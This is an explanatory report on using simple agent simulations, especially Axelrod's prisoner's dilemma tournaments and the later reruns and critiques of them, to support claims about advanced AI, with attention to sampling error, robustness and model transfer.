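# When Simple Agent Simulations Support Claims About Advanced AI

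## What these simulations are and what they are asked to prove

A stylized agent simulation is a computer model in which simplified agents interact under a few fixed rules. Its builders want to isolate a mechanism, so they leave out almost everything else about the real system. Social scientists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s with models of residential segregation and cooperation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), and ecologists developed it under the name "individual-based modeling". Researchers now also apply it to AI. A simulation's target is the real system it is meant to inform people about, which in this report is advanced AI.

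Part of the interest in these simulations comes from a worry that AI systems may interact badly even if each one looks safe alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading algorithms played a major role. They expect such interactions to become more common as AI controls more of the world, and they propose analyzing them with game theory, the mathematics of agents who each pursue their own objectives. Some of these AI systems do not exist yet, but researchers can already run small simulated games.

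### One game, played out

Researchers most often use the prisoner's dilemma for this purpose. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, used these payoffs in the computer tournaments he began in 1979. The game's name comes from a story about two prisoners. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, in the documentation for the Axelrod software library, converts the points into prison terms. A player's score is 5 minus the years served, so two cooperators serve two years each and a betrayed cooperator serves five.

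Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). Yet two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In the iterated version the same two players meet again and again, and a strategy can respond to what happened before. Tit for tat is a very simple strategy of this kind. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Here are five rounds between tit for tat and a player who always defects:

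| Round | Tit for tat plays | Defector plays | Points for tit for tat | Points for the defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 9 |

Over 200 rounds, tit for tat would lose 199 to 204. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that it cannot outscore any opponent it meets. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it never collects the 5 points for a lone defection more often than the other player does.

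### Tournaments and evolving populations

Tit-for-tat can win a tournament because of the format. In a round-robin tournament every strategy plays every other, and in Axelrod's version the winner is the strategy with the most total points, however many matches it lost. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and one defector play 200 rounds per match. Each tit-for-tat player earns 600 points against the other and 199 against the defector, for a total of 799. The defector wins both its matches but finishes with 408 points.

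If the line-up is instead one tit-for-tat player and two defectors, tit for tat gets 398 and each defector gets 404. The ranking flips even though the game, the payoffs and the strategies are unchanged. The result depends on the strategy set, meaning the behaviors the agents can show, and on how many agents use each one.

An evolutionary simulation lets those numbers change. Agents play, and strategies that score well make up a larger share of the next generation. Suppose a large population contains a share *p* of tit-for-tat players, the rest always defect, and each pair plays five rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 15 points each, two defectors earn 5 each, and a mixed pair earns 4 and 9 as in the table. The average scores are then:

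- tit for tat: 15*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 11*p*
- defector: 9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 4*p*

Tit for tat does better when 7*p* is greater than 1, meaning it starts with more than one seventh of the population. If each strategy's next share is proportional to its share times its score, tit for tat grows from 20% to 21.1% in one generation and eventually takes over the whole population. If it starts at 10%, it falls to 9.5% and eventually dies out. One seventh is therefore a threshold, a parameter value at which the outcome changes abruptly. The threshold depends on the number of rounds per match. With *n* rounds it is 1/(2*n* − 3), which is 1 in 397 for matches of 200 rounds. With only two rounds, tit for tat never gets ahead.

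More elaborate models behave similarly. Conitzer and a co-author studied players on a social network where news of a defection spreads from player to player. They found that a gradual change in the parameters could switch the group that sustains cooperation from everyone to no one. Conitzer and Oesterheld take this as a reason to distrust repeated play as a general solution to conflict between AI systems.

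### Runs, seeds and two kinds of error

The population above involves no chance, so repeating the calculation gives the same answer every time. Most simulations do involve chance. Axelrod's tournaments, for example, included a program that cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. Tit for tat should average about 449 points over 200 rounds against this program, but its score will differ from that average by more than 15 points in roughly three matches out of ten.

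This is why reports of simulations count runs. A run is one execution of the program with one setting of its parameters (the payoffs, the number of rounds, the starting shares) and one random seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. Reusing a seed reproduces the same "random" events exactly, so researchers change it to get a different history. A parameter sweep is a set of runs across chosen parameter values, such as matches of 5, 50 and 200 rounds.

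Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, warns that a single run can mislead and advises doing several dozen runs with identical parameters and different seeds to find out which results are typical. Sampling error is the uncertainty that remains because the number of runs is finite, and more runs reduce it.

Model error is the gap between what the model would show after infinitely many runs and what the target does. A million matches would establish tit for tat's average score against a coin-flipping opponent to within a fraction of a point. They would not show whether any AI system plays like tit for tat, or whether its dealings with other systems have payoffs like these. Reports of simulations often display the number of runs prominently, but this number affects only the first kind of error.

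### Agents that run on language models

The agents described so far follow rules that someone wrote by hand, and a rule such as tit for tat can be stated in one sentence. An LLM agent instead gets its choices from a large language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as the model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that writes the prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of what has happened. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harness would describe the game and its history in words, then extract a move from the model's reply.

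The agent's strategy isn't written in the code, so researchers have to discover it by letting the agent play. The strategy they find depends on both the model and the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment with Hanabi, a card game in which partners must reason about each other's beliefs. An older model, GPT-4-turbo, reached about half the maximum score when the harness added explicit reasoning about the partner and a self-checking step. Without those additions, its score fell almost to zero.

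LLM agents also bring difficulties that hand-written rules do not. Their behavior can shift with the wording of a prompt. The game may have appeared in the training data, which is likely for one as famous as the prisoner's dilemma. Small variations in one agent's output cascade through later exchanges, so runs differ more and are harder to reproduce. Words such as "teamwork" or "discussion" carry human connotations that the simulation may not warrant. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how much behavior to leave to the language model and how much to fix in rules as a central design question, and describes methods for validating such simulations as still "nascent".

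Using LLM agents narrows the gap between these simulations and advanced AI in one respect, because the players are themselves AI systems. But the payoffs are as stylized as before, and the players still have only two available moves and no outside world.

### Four strengths of claim

People use these models to support claims of very different strength. A second game, from Conitzer and Oesterheld, illustrates the differences. Two AI agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if they tie. Each agent's payoff therefore depends a good deal on quality, which is all that the human users want. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its partner then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting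 continues until both choose zero. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone.

One possibility claim is that agents with nearly the right goals can still produce the worst outcome. A single example proves this, and it also refutes the view that aligning each agent separately is always enough.

A mechanism claim goes further and identifies the cause of the decline in quality, which here is the bonus for undercutting. Removing the bonus supports this claim, because neither agent then gains by leaving 7 and quality doesn't start to fall.

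A tendency claim states how generally the effect occurs and under which conditions. Here, when quality moves in whole steps, it slides down only if the bonus is above 2. With a bonus of 1, two agents at 7 get 7.5 each, and one that dropped to 6 would get only 7, so high quality is stable. Conitzer and Oesterheld make a tendency claim when they write that typical learning algorithms would converge to zero quality in their version of the game if the algorithms consider only the learner's own payoff.

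The strongest claim is a forecast about a named real system, for example that the AI agents two particular companies deploy next year will degrade a service they run together. The game can't support this forecast, because it depends on whether those agents receive anything like the bonus, how large it is, and whether someone would notice and intervene.

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between "how-possibly" explanations, which give a way something could come about, and "how-actually" explanations, which give the way it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman argue that a model needs no comparison with data if it is meant to illustrate that something is theoretically possible. Many authors do require such a comparison, called validation, when a model is meant to explain real events or guide policy.

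Axelrod holds that agent-based models need not represent any particular application accurately, because their purpose is to deepen understanding of processes that may appear in many places. In his example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a family moves only if more than a third of its immediate neighbors are of a different type, yet sharply segregated neighborhoods still form. He adds that predicting interest rates three months ahead requires a model that is as accurate as possible. Simplicity makes a mechanism easier to see but a forecast less reliable, so it is inconsistent to defend a model as "only a toy" and then forecast from it.

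### From code to a statement about AI

Between a program and a sentence about advanced AI lie several steps, and each one adds something that the previous one did not contain. In the small tournament above they might run as follows:

1. Code: a program plays the matches and prints 799, 799 and 408.
2. Model result: with these payoffs and this line-up, tit for tat outscores the defector.
3. General statement: among agents who meet repeatedly, those who cooperate and retaliate do better than those who exploit.
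4. Statement about advanced AI: AI systems that deal with each other repeatedly will come to cooperate.

The step from code to model result fails if the program does something other than what its authors describe. Axelrod calls a correct match between program and description "internal validity" and distinguishes it from whether the model fits the world. One of his results was so counterintuitive that it took him several weeks to determine whether it came from the model or from a bug. If a simulation has random elements, this step can also fail because the authors ran it too few times.

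A line-up with two defectors reverses the ranking, which counts against the general statement. A result is robust if it persists when the assumptions behind it change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways to test for this. Researchers can vary the numerical settings, such as the length of a match. They can change the structure of the model, for example by letting agents choose their partners. Or they can rebuild the model in a different framework, for example by replacing simulated agents with equations.

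The last step is transfer, from "this happens in the model" to "this happens in the target". It can fail because real systems lack a feature that the mechanism needs or have one that the model omits. Conitzer and Oesterheld give examples of omitted features. An AI agent may face a copy of itself, and two agents may be able to read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can then sustain cooperation in a single round, without retaliation. In that case, the general statement about repeated meetings could be true and still not reliably explain why such systems cooperate or predict whether they will.

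| Step | What can go wrong | Checks that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Code to model result | The program departs from its description, or luck decides the reported figure | Inspecting and rerunning the code; judging the number of runs |
| Model result to general statement | The result holds only for the chosen settings or strategies, or on one side of a threshold | Judging thresholds and robustness |
| General statement to advanced AI | The model and the real systems differ in a feature that matters | Comparing features; looking at games and incidents with real AI agents |

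A reviewer has to write the claim down before making these checks, because the strength of the claim determines how many it must pass. A claim that something is possible among simulated agents must pass only the first, while a forecast about advanced AI must pass all three. Running the simulation more times does not help a forecast pass the third.

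## What Axelrod ran and what he concluded

Axelrod wanted practical advice from his tournaments. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he traces the project to questions such as how severely the United States should punish a hostile act by the Soviet Union. Psychologists had published hundreds of articles on the prisoner's dilemma, but nearly all their subjects were new to the game. Axelrod therefore asked people who had published on game theory to write programs to play it. He called his paper on the results, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), a "primer" on playing the game well.

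### Two tournaments

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted programs | 14, mostly from published game theorists | 62, mostly from computer hobbyists, in six countries |
| Added by Axelrod | A program that moves at random | The same |
| Length of a match | 200 moves | Random, with a 0.346% chance of ending at each move |
| Matches per pair | 5 | 5, averaging 151 moves |
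| Tit for tat's average score | 504.5 | 434.7 |
| Runner-up's average score | 500.4 | 433.9 |

Axelrod's two tournaments were round-robins in which each program also played a copy of itself. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat to both, winning the first by 0.8% and the second by 0.2%. Some entries chose moves at random, and Axelrod drew the five match lengths for the second tournament only once. Different random moves or match lengths could plausibly have reversed the 0.2% gap.

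Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, ignoring the last couple of moves. In the first tournament, the eight nice entries took the top eight places with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Two nice programs earned about 600 points each when they met, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages substantially.

The order among those eight depended heavily on a program called Downing, which came tenth. Downing estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose the moves that these estimates implied would give the best long-run score. It initially assumed that opponents would not respond to its behavior, so it defected on the first two moves. Tit for tat's replies soon led it to cooperate, and tit for tat averaged 597 points against it. Six of the other nice entries fell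 into long exchanges of defections with Downing and averaged between 158 and 309 points.

Tit for tat would not have won Axelrod's first tournament without one mediocre opponent, Downing. Axelrod published the score of every program against every other, and with Downing removed, Rudy Nydegger's third-place entry would have won with about 509 points to tit for tat's 498.

Axelrod himself looked for programs that would have beaten tit for tat, and he reported three:

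- Downing with a more optimistic starting assumption would have averaged 542 points.
- Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, and nobody submitted it.
- Look Ahead, which borrowed techniques from chess programs, would have averaged 520. It had won a small preliminary tournament that most of the entrants had read about.

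Entrants to the second tournament received a detailed analysis of the first, including these findings, and knew that their rivals had it too. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) presents the entrants' ability to learn from the first round as a central feature of the design. The rules allowed anyone to submit tit for tat, but only Rapoport did.

Axelrod also changed matches to end at random, so that players wouldn't know which move was the last. When players know, they can defect on that move without fear of retaliation. Both can then expect a defection on the last move whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate on the move before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move back to the first.

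Many entrants concluded from the first tournament that their programs should be nice and forgiving, and 39 of the 62 programs were nice. Other entrants wrote programs to exploit those. One such program, Tester, defected on the first move to see whether its opponent would retaliate. If the opponent did, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it soon began defecting on every other move. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had entered tit for two tats, which never retaliated against Tester because the defections never came twice in a row. Tit for two tats would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second. Tester came 46th because too many of its other opponents retaliated.

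Niceness remained a good predictor of success. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice and 14 of the bottom 15 were not, and the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58. The average score per move also rose from 2.10 to 2.60, compared with the 3 that constant mutual cooperation would give.

### How Axelrod tested the result

Axelrod knew that a strategy's score depends on its opponents, so he asked whether tit for tat would still have won against a different mix. He first ran an evolutionary simulation like the one described earlier, starting with equal numbers of all 63 programs. Tit for tat took the lead and kept it for 1,000 generations. Hoffmann (2000) reports in *Twenty Years on* that by then, strategies that reciprocate cooperation made up about 75% of the population.

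The simulation also showed why an exploiter's success may not last. Paul Harrington's program, the only entry in the top 15 that was not nice, had come eighth in the tournament. Its share grew for about 200 generations while it had weak programs to exploit. As those disappeared, its scores fell, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct. Axelrod called the simulation "ecological" rather than evolutionary because no new strategies could appear in it. A strategy that would have beaten tit for tat could not enter if nobody had submitted it.

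For his second check he built six altered versions of the tournament. A program's scores against just five of the entries accounted for 96% of the variation in overall scores, so he treated each of the five as the representative of a larger group of opponents. In each of five versions, he made a different group count five times as much. The sixth version magnified the part of the scores that the five representatives did not explain. Tit for tat won five of the six versions and came second in the other.

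Tit for tat lost one version to an entry by Robert Leyland that had come 49th in the real tournament, about 50 points behind it. Leyland's program scored 90 points more than tit for tat against the representative given extra weight in that version. Under Axelrod's formula, the extra weight was worth about 71 points to Leyland's program, enough to overtake tit for tat. A large change in the mix of opponents could therefore move a program from the bottom third to first place, which makes tit for tat's steadiness across the six versions more impressive. However, all six versions reused the same matches between the same 63 programs, so they tested tit for tat only against new proportions of the same opponents.

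Axelrod also changed the game itself. He reran the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread the other's move, and tit for tat still won, although single errors sometimes set off long runs of retaliation. He also placed four copies of each second-round program on a grid where players met only their four neighbors and copied the most successful one. In ten runs from different random starting positions, every program that was not nice died out. But five programs ended up with more territory than tit for tat, which held 17 squares on average. Nydegger's new entry, which had come 31st in the tournament, held 40. It did unusually well against a few opponents, and on the grid a program that scores well locally is copied by its neighbors even if its average score is mediocre.

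According to Hoffmann, Axelrod ran a later experiment in 1987 that allowed new strategies to appear. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method that mutates and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Most runs against the old tournament entries produced strategies that resembled tit for tat. When the evolving strategies played one another instead, defectors spread at first and then lost ground to conditional cooperators.

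These checks support the success of reciprocity in general more than that of tit for tat in particular. Later tests by other researchers had mixed results. For example, in the much larger field assembled for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), the highest-placed program from 1980 came only 16th.

### The four qualities and the advice

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". It never defects first, it retaliates immediately when the other player defects, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and its behavior is easy to recognize.

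The tournaments support some of these explanations better than others. The evidence for niceness is strong because it comes from dozens of programs across two tournaments. Retaliation mattered in the second tournament because of programs like Tester. In support of forgiveness, the lowest-scoring nice entry in the first tournament was also the least forgiving, answering a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. But tit for two tats, which was more forgiving than tit for tat, would have won the first tournament if it had been entered and came 24th in the second. Axelrod therefore wrote that the best level of forgiveness depends on the environment.

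Clarity is harder to assess because Axelrod did not measure it across the entries as he did niceness. He suggested that tit for tat benefited because other entrants expected to meet it and designed their programs to cooperate with it. If so, it succeeded partly because entrants already knew it, and an equally simple but unfamiliar strategy might have done less well.

Axelrod turned these findings into advice for players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They should not envy the other player's score, defect first, or be "too clever", and they should "reciprocate both cooperation and defection". The advice against being too clever fits the failure of several elaborate entries. It fits less well with Look Ahead and the optimistic Downing, two of the programs that would have won the first tournament, because both were sophisticated. Short programs also did not do significantly better than long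 ones.

Axelrod's main advice to reformers, meaning people who can change the situation itself, was to "enlarge the shadow of the future". This meant making relationships last longer and meetings more frequent, so that a player has more to lose by defecting now. He also recommended changing the payoffs, teaching people to care about one another and to reciprocate, and helping players recognize each other and see what the other has done. This advice depends more on his mathematical results than on the tournament rankings, and it doesn't require tit for tat to be the best strategy.

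Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against all opponents when the future matters enough, and wrote that the winning program, tit for tat, could not be called ideal. He suggested that returning "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" might work better, because it would let feuds die down.

### How the claim widened

The narrowest conclusion is that tit for tat had the highest average score against two particular sets of programs. Axelrod first extended this by calling tit for tat "a very robust rule" that does well in a wide range of environments. His new evidence was the set of checks described above, but the broader claim also depends on the assumption that the submitted programs, in various proportions, covered the kinds of opponent a player might meet elsewhere.

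His next paper, *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (1981), moved from programs to self-interested agents in general, and its abstract lists international politics and economic exchange among the fields where the problem arises. He also proved that if everyone plays tit for tat and future meetings matter enough, nobody can gain by switching to another strategy. A population that always defects is stable too, but a small group of tit-for-tat players can break into it if they meet one another often enough. These results cover every possible strategy, so unlike the tournament results, they don't depend on which programs were entered. They assume a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players who recognize each other and remember what happened. To predict which strategies will spread, Axelrod also had to assume that successful ones become more common.

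Axelrod extended the work to biology the same year, in a *Science* paper with the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton. They treated points as offspring, so natural selection replaced deliberate choice and even bacteria could have strategies. Their evidence came from other biologists' observations. In one species of hydra, a small freshwater animal, algae pass to the next generation through the egg, and the partnership is stable. In two other species, the algae are not passed on through the egg, and they infect weakened animals and behave more like parasites. The theory predicts this pattern if lasting relationships favor cooperation.

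It is much weaker evidence for tit for tat, because other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that each partner would gain in the short run by defecting, and the chapter based on the paper includes no measurements of that gain for its examples. Axelrod and Hamilton offered some applications only as possibilities. They suggested that chromosomes competing to enter an egg might help explain Down's syndrome, and called one step in that argument "pure speculation".

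Axelrod used trench warfare in the First World War as a detailed human case. The sociologist Tony Ashworth had collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. He estimated that a system of "live and let live", in which opposing troops avoided seriously harming each other, occurred in about a third of the divisions' tours in the trenches. Axelrod argued that the troops faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weakening the enemy was always useful in case of a major battle, but both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, and the same units faced each other for long periods.

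How the truces ended is the most informative part of the case. Headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches, which soldiers could not fake because a raid produced either prisoners or casualties. Once units could no longer choose restraint, the truces collapsed, as one would expect from the theory. Other details fit tit for tat less well. Soldiers often returned two or three shots for one. Early on, some arranged truces by shouting, whereas players in the tournaments could communicate only through their moves. Some came to care about the men opposite, which changed the payoffs. Axelrod inferred the original payoffs from the soldiers' situation and treated a battalion of about a thousand men as a single player. Ashworth had not described the truces as a prisoner's dilemma.

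Axelrod extended his conclusions last to international politics, where he offered the least new evidence. He suggested that his advice to players might also serve national leaders. He recommended that the United States respond quickly to apparent Soviet violations of arms control agreements, and that negotiators divide treaties into many small steps so that cheating at any one step would gain little. He wrote that he had begun the project believing one should be slow to anger, and that the tournament results had changed his mind. He offered historical illustrations as support, such as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor after American economic sanctions.

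Applying the tournament results to states assumes that they act enough like single players, that their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and that each can see what the other has done. Axelrod acknowledged that a realistic account would also need ideology, bureaucratic politics, coalitions and leadership, but added, "Nevertheless, we can use all the insights we can get." The programs included none of those factors, so their scores cannot show whether quick retaliation would calm or worsen a nuclear crisis.

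## Which of Axelrod's conclusions survived later tests

Axelrod published enough detail for others to check his work, and for more than forty years they have rerun the tournaments, changed the rules, let populations evolve for much longer and added hundreds of new strategies. Reciprocity in general has held up well, tit for tat less so, and some of Axelrod's advice to players now looks wrong.

### Did tit for tat really win?

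Vincent Knight, a mathematician at Cardiff University, tried to rerun the first tournament and reported the results in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on his blog, Un peu de math. The original programs are lost, so he used versions that contributors to the Axelrod software library had rebuilt from Axelrod's written descriptions. Over 500 repetitions, tit for tat came eighth out of 15, and Grofman's program, which had come fourth in the original, came first. But the eight nice programs still filled the top eight places, and their scores were close.

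The Fortran code of all 63 programs in the second tournament survives. Knight and several colleagues changed it only as much as a modern compiler required, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reports the results of 25,000 repetitions. Tit for tat had the highest average score and won 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's program, which had come third in 1980, won 31%. It plays much like tit for tat but tries to break out of long exchanges of defections, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting. Axelrod's single run therefore produced the most likely winner, but a different program would have won more than a third of the time with other random draws.

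Most of the programs that changed rank moved by one to three places, but Danny Champion's dropped from second to 12th. Its surviving code never resets the count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count can carry over from one match to the next. Knight's team corrected this error but could not establish whether it had affected Axelrod's published scores.

The two reruns probably differ because Knight's team had the entrants' own code for the second tournament and only prose descriptions for the first. Axelrod's paper does not fully specify some of the early programs, including Graaskamp's. Small errors in rebuilding that program could matter a great deal because the order of the eight nice entries depended largely on their scores against it and Downing, as Rapoport and colleagues point out. Grofman's score rose from 482 points to about 505 in the rerun. Chance alone would rarely add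 that much, so at least one rebuilt program probably behaves differently from the original. The second tournament had four times as many entries, so each one had less influence. Knight also suggests that Axelrod's original figures may have been wrong or come from too few matches, which nobody can rule out without the original code.

### Would it win under other rules?

Rapoport and colleagues reran Axelrod's first tournament with group stages and a final instead of a single round-robin, using the match scores he had published. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent the winner of each group to a three-way final. Tit for tat reached the final in 42.1% of cases, more often than any other program, but it won only 11.0% of the tournaments. The programs that Axelrod had ranked second and sixth won 30.0% and 24.8%.

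The second- and sixth-ranked programs each beat tit for tat 600 to 595, the score that results if they cooperate for 198 rounds and then defect twice. In a final against tit for tat and Nydegger's program, the sixth-ranked program gets 1,796 points and the other two get 1,795. So this reanalysis mainly shows that the nice programs score so closely that, when they meet only each other, a defection at the end can decide the winner.

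Changing the criterion for success has a larger effect. If the winner is the program that outscores the most opponents, tit for tat comes last, because it never outscores anyone. Rankings by wins and by points were almost uncorrelated in the first tournament (−0.10) and negatively correlated in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs (−0.45). Counting wins also changes the problem being studied, because it gives players no reason to value mutual cooperation. Points are the sensible measure for a trader who wants to make money, but rival states, to whom Axelrod also offered his advice, may care more about their relative power.

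Rapoport and colleagues also object that Axelrod used only one set of payoffs. In earlier experiments, Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah had people play seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. In the version with the least cooperation, each player earns 1 point when both cooperate, but a player who cooperates and is betrayed loses 50. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit for tat would not win a tournament with even more extreme payoffs. They did not run one, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which the winner changed with the payoffs.

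Knight's team tested the effect of adding new opponents to the second tournament, drawing on 209 strategies from the Axelrod library that were not in the 1980 field. Tit for tat won in 85% of cases with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These figures cover more than 78 million line-ups, but all of them reuse the same recorded matches, and the original 63 programs always make up most of the field. The original field was unusually cooperative, with programs cooperating on 75% of their moves, compared with 63% when all 272 strategies played together. In that larger tournament, Borufsen's program placed highest among the 1980 entries.

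### Does it take over a population?

Axelrod's evolutionary simulation contained a slip. It reused scores from the second tournament, whose five match lengths he had fixed in advance, so the evolving programs played games with a fixed last round.

In a game of known length, selection can unravel cooperation from the last round backward, just as the players' reasoning can. Suppose every program plays tit for tat for 200 rounds and earns 600 points per match. A program that plays tit for tat but always defects in round 200 earns 602 against them, so it spreads. It keeps its advantage as it becomes common, because it earns 598 against a copy of itself, while tit for tat earns 597 against it. Once it has taken over, a program that defects from round 199 onward can displace it in the same way.

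Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation because the limited set of strategies had removed this incentive. In new simulations that preserved the incentive, he found that cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually eliminated it.

The game theorist Ken Binmore agrees about the slip but does not think it invalidates the result. In a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he notes that none of the 63 programs tried to exploit a known ending. Bruce Linster recalculated the payoffs for an infinitely repeated game in his dissertation, *Essays on Cooperation and Competition*, and according to Binmore his results were close to Axelrod's.

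In those results, however, several strategies survive together, and tit for tat, the most common, makes up only a little more than a sixth of the population. Linster also explored all the starting mixes of the 63 programs, and tit for tat finished as the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time, a much poorer record than in Axelrod's six altered mixes.

Linster then replaced the 63 programs with the 26 simplest ones, those with no more than two internal states. From a wide range of starting mixes, a strategy called Grim came to make up more than half the population. Grim cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It is nice and retaliates, but it never forgives, so its success counts against Axelrod's claim that forgiveness is essential.

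Niceness has also fared worse in evolving populations than in tournaments. When Axelrod let new strategies evolve in 1987, strategies that defect first were thriving at the end of 11 of his 40 runs. He expected them to die out after eliminating the players they exploited. Binmore reports that Probst ran many more simulations for much longer and found the opposite, with strategies like tit for tat doing well for a while but "mean machines" winning in the long run.

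The simplest of these, tat for tit, starts by defecting and keeps defecting until the other player defects too. It then cooperates until the other player defects again. Two such players defect once against each other and cooperate for the rest of the match. Probst's results are therefore evidence against niceness but not against cooperation, since these strategies cooperate once they learn that the opponent is not easy to exploit. Binmore adds that the soldiers in Axelrod's trench-warfare example did not start by being nice to each other either.

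Hoffmann reviewed many other evolutionary simulations and found that cooperation based on reciprocity emerges under a wide range of assumptions, even in populations that start with only defectors. Strategies other than tit for tat can sustain cooperation, and some simulations end in defection.

### What happens when players make mistakes?

Tit for tat cannot recover from an accident. In the table below, two players are cooperating when the first one defects by mistake in round 2. The middle column shows two tit-for-tat players. The last column shows two players using win-stay, lose-shift, which the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund promoted as an alternative in 1993. This strategy repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

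| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| 2 | Defect (mistake), cooperate | Defect (mistake), cooperate |
| 3 | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |
| 4 | Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| 5 | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate |

After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until someone makes another, and they average 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. The second mistake is as likely to lock them into mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a long enough match with occasional mistakes, they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter in mutual defection. They then average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes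 delay this outcome but don't change the long-run average.

Win-stay, lose-shift players recover after one round of mutual defection, but they cooperate every other round with a player who always defects. They earn 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, while the defector averages 3 points, as much as each of two cooperators earns. Defectors can therefore invade a population that uses this strategy.

Nowak and Sigmund had earlier studied another remedy, generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected. This strategy is close to the "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" that Axelrod suggested. If it cooperates after a third of defections, two players using it usually return to cooperation within a few rounds of a mistake. A player who always defects against it averages about 2.3 points per round, less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

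The simulations confirm that mistakes hurt tit for tat, although it survived Axelrod's own test with misread moves. When Knight's team gave each move in the second tournament a 1% chance of being reversed, several mid-ranking programs rose to the top, and Borufsen's finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The team calls this test somewhat unfair to the entrants, who might have written different programs if they had expected mistakes.

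An unforgiving strategy can do well even when some moves are mistakes. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 176 strategies in which 5% of moves were reversed. The winner was designed for games with mistakes and models its opponent's behavior before deciding how to respond. But ninth place went to a version of tit for tat that defects forever after two defections in a row. Giving up on an opponent loses some good partners by mistake, but it also limits losses to bad ones.

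### Can an established strategy keep newcomers out?

Axelrod proved that a lone newcomer cannot do better than an established population of tit-for-tat players. That proof still stands, but it does not rule out a newcomer that does equally well. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no strategy in the repeated game can resist every possible invasion.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how defectors can invade a population of tit-for-tat players in two steps. First, players who always cooperate can become more common by chance, because they earn the same as tit-for-tat players when the two kinds mix. Defectors can then spread because players who always cooperate don't retaliate.

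In the five-round matches used earlier, everyone in a mixed population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earns 15 points per match. A defector earns 9 points against tit for tat and 25 against an unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up a share *x* of the population, the defector averages 9 + 16*x* points, which is more than 15 once *x* exceeds three eighths. Defectors can then spread, although they could not have invaded a population of only tit-for-tat players.

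García and van Veelen report that when the set of possible strategies has no limit, some sequence of new strategies can dislodge any equilibrium. Populations therefore cycle between cooperation and defection. A short simulation can easily end before this cycling appears. Axelrod's evolutionary runs in 1987 lasted 50 to 150 generations, while Kristian Lindgren's later runs lasted up to 90,000.

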